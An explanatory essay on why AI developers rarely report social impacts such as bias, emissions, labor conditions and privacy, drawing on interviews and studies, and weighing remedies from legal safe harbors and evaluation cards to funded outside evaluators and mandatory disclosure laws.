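Interviews like these can show which explanations people in the field find plausible, but not how common a motive is or whether it caused a particular omission. The answers deserve the most weight when interviewees admit something unflattering about their own employer, and the least when they guess about other companies. The interview guide also included a question about evaluations that the interviewee's organization had run but not published. The paper doesn't report the answers, so it is unclear how often a zero means that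 a company ran a test without publishing the result rather than that nobody ran one.

### What the interviewees said

One company employee said that their workplace often runs evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." The same person said that bias is something "we downplay" in the current political climate and that it was "not a priority right now". Another company employee, speaking about companies in general, called the environment "a touchy subject" and said that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad", so they report nothing.

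The interviewees gave two reasons why sensitive content gets the most attention. An academic said businesses worry about their reputations, and that toxicity is "in the corporate risk management model" while bias and uneven performance mostly aren't. A startup employee thought people know better how to measure sensitive content, whereas the other dimensions are "fairly nebulous and hard to measure."

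Ease of measurement can't fully explain which impacts developers report. Disparate performance is one of the easier dimensions to test, since a developer can give the model the same exam in two languages, yet fewer launch reports cover it than cover sensitive content. The developers that do report it tend to be those that promote their models' language coverage. EuroLLM, a European project, and Sarvam, an Indian company, both build models for many languages. They scored 3 and 2 on disparate performance, and both scored zero on bias. Alibaba averages 1.4 on disparate performance and zero on bias, and Mistral averages 1.36 and 0.27. For these developers, a table of results by language is also advertising, which fits the remark about product adoption.

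Some interviewees blamed limited resources. One at a nonprofit mentioned a shortage of research staff, and one at a company said designing new evaluation frameworks was "incredibly time consuming". Staff shortages probably aren't the main cause, because launch reports from companies and nonprofits score the same on average, 0.56 out of 3.

### Difficulty or priorities?

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* attributes the thin reporting on privacy and labor to a lack of reliable methods, which hampers even well-meaning developers. Developers had already shown that they could report environmental impacts, so the paper attributes the fall in that reporting to changed priorities.

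The study's data fit the first explanation poorly. Sixteen of the 54 developers scored above zero on privacy at least once, and Google averaged 1.27 over fifteen releases. Outside evaluators contributed 162 privacy entries. A common privacy test is to give the model the opening of a document from its training data and count how often the model recites the rest. The developer has the training data, so it is usually better placed to run this test than an outsider.

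Six developers scored above zero on labor: Google, OpenAI, Cohere, Alibaba, BigScience and the Allen Institute for AI. Google earned 10 of the 23 points that all launch reports received. Reporting on labor mostly requires looking up facts, such as how many people worked on the data and what they earned. The paper's appendix lists three established standards for judging such work, including the Fairwork principles from the Oxford Internet Institute. A developer that hires through contractors may not know what the workers earn, but it can ask the contractors or require the information in the contract.

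Difficulty could explain why few reports score 3 on these dimensions, but it is a weak explanation for the scores of 0, since a vague sentence is enough to score 1.

The case that priorities changed is stronger for environmental impact, where Meta kept publishing detailed figures through 2025. But difficulty is also a factor. One interviewee said that some companies that rent out computing power "will not tell you the zip code of their data center", and a developer can't calculate its emissions properly without knowing the location.

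### What outsiders can't find out

Emissions from training depend on the local grid as well as on the electricity used. Training the imaginary model Larch used 504,000 kilowatt-hours. This would have produced about 350 tonnes of carbon dioxide on a coal-heavy grid emitting 0.7 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, but about 25 tonnes on a mostly nuclear or hydroelectric grid emitting 0.05 kilograms.

An outsider who knew the electricity use exactly but not the location could therefore be wrong by a factor of 14. Outsiders rarely know the electricity use either. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can measure the power it draws while answering questions, but they can't tell from the parameters how long training took, which chips it used, or how many failed attempts came first. Once the developer discloses the energy use and the location, outsiders can easily estimate the emissions, because carbon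 figures for most grids are public.

Labor is harder still for outsiders to study. Suppose Larch's developer paid a contractor to have 300 people in Kenya and 100 in the Philippines label violent text. No test of Larch would reveal this. A journalist might find twenty of the workers and learn what they earned and whether they had access to counseling. But the journalist couldn't tell whether those twenty were typical or how many others there were. The workers might not know whether they had labeled text for Larch's developer or for another of the contractor's clients. The developer could answer most of these questions from its contracts and invoices.

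More outside testing therefore can't fill every gap, however good the testers are. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* proposes several remedies that address different causes.

### Legal protection

A safe harbor is a legal rule or company policy that protects people from punishment if they act in good faith. Outside researchers want one because they risk losing access or facing legal threats when they probe models, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) points out. Protections for people who look for security holes don't necessarily help, because someone who gets a chatbot to produce a thousand racist sentences in order to count them may break its terms of use without finding any security hole. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said at a workshop that the law needs to explicitly cover research on bias, discrimination and toxicity (Stanford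 HAI, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, 2024).

A very broad safe harbor could protect careless or malicious people and leave nobody liable for the damage they cause. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends narrower safe harbors that apply only to auditors who follow established best practices.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* also proposes protecting developers that report honestly. A company that publishes evidence of discrimination by its model may help people sue it, so its lawyers have reason to prefer silence. But some of those people may have a good case, and a rule that kept the evidence out of court would protect the company but hurt them. No law can prevent embarrassing headlines, and the interviewee thought embarrassment kept companies quiet about the environment.

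### Templates and Evaluation Cards

When all developers fill in a standard template, readers can compare their answers and see what each left blank. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, says in *AI System Disclosures* that standard, regular disclosure is more useful for accountability than disclosure at a company's discretion.

But developers can leave parts of a template blank. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined model cards on Hugging Face in *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI*. The environmental impact section was among those that developers filled in least often, according to *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*.

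Developers can also fill in a template without learning much. "Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?" warns that drawing attention to gaps could encourage superficial compliance. For example, a developer might run the easiest bias test available, one that covers only men and women, and mark bias as evaluated.

EvalEval's Evaluation Cards use software that collects published results from leaderboards and other sources and puts them into a common format, so they don't rely on developers to complete a form. For each benchmark, the software checks for 28 pieces of information, such as the test's purpose, scoring and known limitations. For each result, it checks whether anyone has published the settings needed to run the test again. The cards show which items are missing, but they don't give grades or rank anyone by completeness.

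In *Evaluation Cards*, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) applied this to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting, usually the maximum length of an answer or the "temperature", which controls how random the answers are. For the median benchmark, only 10.7% of the documentation was available. They also compared 180 cases in which a developer and an outsider had both reported results for the same model on the same benchmark. Outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and developers supplied none.

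Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. When several organizations had reported on the same metric, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in about half of cases. A score from only one party therefore deserves some caution, although different settings may explain many of the disagreements.

A blank on an evaluation card doesn't prove that a developer withheld something, because the developer may have forgotten to report the information or published it somewhere the software didn't look. The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* treats a missing field as "a claim not made", which seems right. The Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* goes further, calling it "a claim intentionally not made".

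The cards could improve reporting on bias, toxicity, privacy and disparate performance, which all have benchmarks. They do little for reporting on labor or the cost of training, because their fields describe tests and how people ran them, with no obvious place for a developer's electricity use or contracts with data workers.

### Shared tools for energy and computing

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* suggests public infrastructure that would let developers report computing and energy use securely. For example, a data center's software might enter meter readings directly into a standard report. Free programs such as CodeCarbon already use the hardware and running time to estimate emissions. Automatic reporting would help small developers most, since they can't easily assign someone to do the calculation.

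However, the companies that own the data centers would have to cooperate, and some won't even disclose a location. Researchers also disagree about what belongs in the total. One developer might count only the final training run, while another also counts failed runs and chip manufacturing, so the same tool would produce figures that nobody could compare. A tool also wouldn't persuade a company to publish figures it already has and prefers to withhold.

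### Outside evaluators and who pays them

Steady funding would let outsiders test more models, including the less popular ones they now tend to ignore. But the source of the money is a problem. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that developers fund some of the organizations that help evaluate their models. It also found that a small set of foundations, companies and governments provides much of the money, and that the concentration is greater than chance would produce. The study could trace only disclosed funding, so there may be more ties between developers and evaluators than it found.

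Epoch AI's *Our funding*, for example, lists work for OpenAI on developing the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and work for Google DeepMind on using it to evaluate one of DeepMind's systems. These ties don't show that any result was wrong, and publishing them helps readers judge for themselves. But an evaluator that hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

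Outside funding doesn't guarantee an evaluator's independence if the developer still controls access to the model. Adan and colleagues studied twelve evaluation projects in Africa and found that evaluators who designed their own tests, but didn't control the computing power, funding or model access they needed, were at most partly independent. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), outside evaluations of the leading companies typically happen when the company agrees to or pays for them, so the company sets the terms.

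Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to host independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's, though disputes over publishing the findings have already arisen. Such evaluators could in principle read the electricity bills and labor contracts that other outsiders never see, but so far they have had other priorities. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators begin with how companies monitor and restrict the AI agents they use internally, and whether models behave as intended. Anka Reuel, a lead author of the social impact study, co-wrote that paper.

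### Mandatory disclosure

Only a legal requirement would work on developers that have the information but don't want to share it. If every company had to publish its emissions, none would look worse than its competitors just for disclosing them. An interviewee at a nonprofit said that better reporting "means legislation". An academic added that governments should also take technical advice from people outside the companies, so that the industry doesn't write its own rules.

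"Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?" warns that new requirements could burden small developers and organizations in poorer countries the most. Google can assign a team to the paperwork, while a university group with one model may decide not to release it. Exempting small developers would avoid this problem, but outsiders often haven't tested their models either. A better compromise might be to ask every developer for a few facts that are easy to report, such as chip-hours, data center location and the number of contract workers.

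Brundage and colleagues raise a different objection, that many important details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them. They propose that auditors see the details and publish their conclusions. This approach suits security measures better than it suits pay or carbon emissions, which many companies in other industries already publish.

Existing law covers little of this. As adopted in 2024, the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the computing power used in training, known or estimated energy consumption and, where applicable, methods for detecting bias in the data. Developers must give this documentation to regulators on request but don't have to publish it, though they must publish a summary of the training data. The required documentation doesn't include the pay or conditions of data workers, and many open models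 are exempt from the documentation requirement unless they pose "systemic risk".

Models that do pose such risk face stricter rules. Their developers must evaluate them under standardized protocols, as Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) note in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice commit to using qualified independent evaluators, as Charnock and colleagues report. But that part of the code mainly covers dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI.

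An Illinois law, SB 315, has a similar focus. According to Charnock and colleagues, it requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess "catastrophic risks", and to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply. Neither duty requires a bias test, an emissions figure or any information about data workers, so a company could meet both and still score zero on all seven dimensions.
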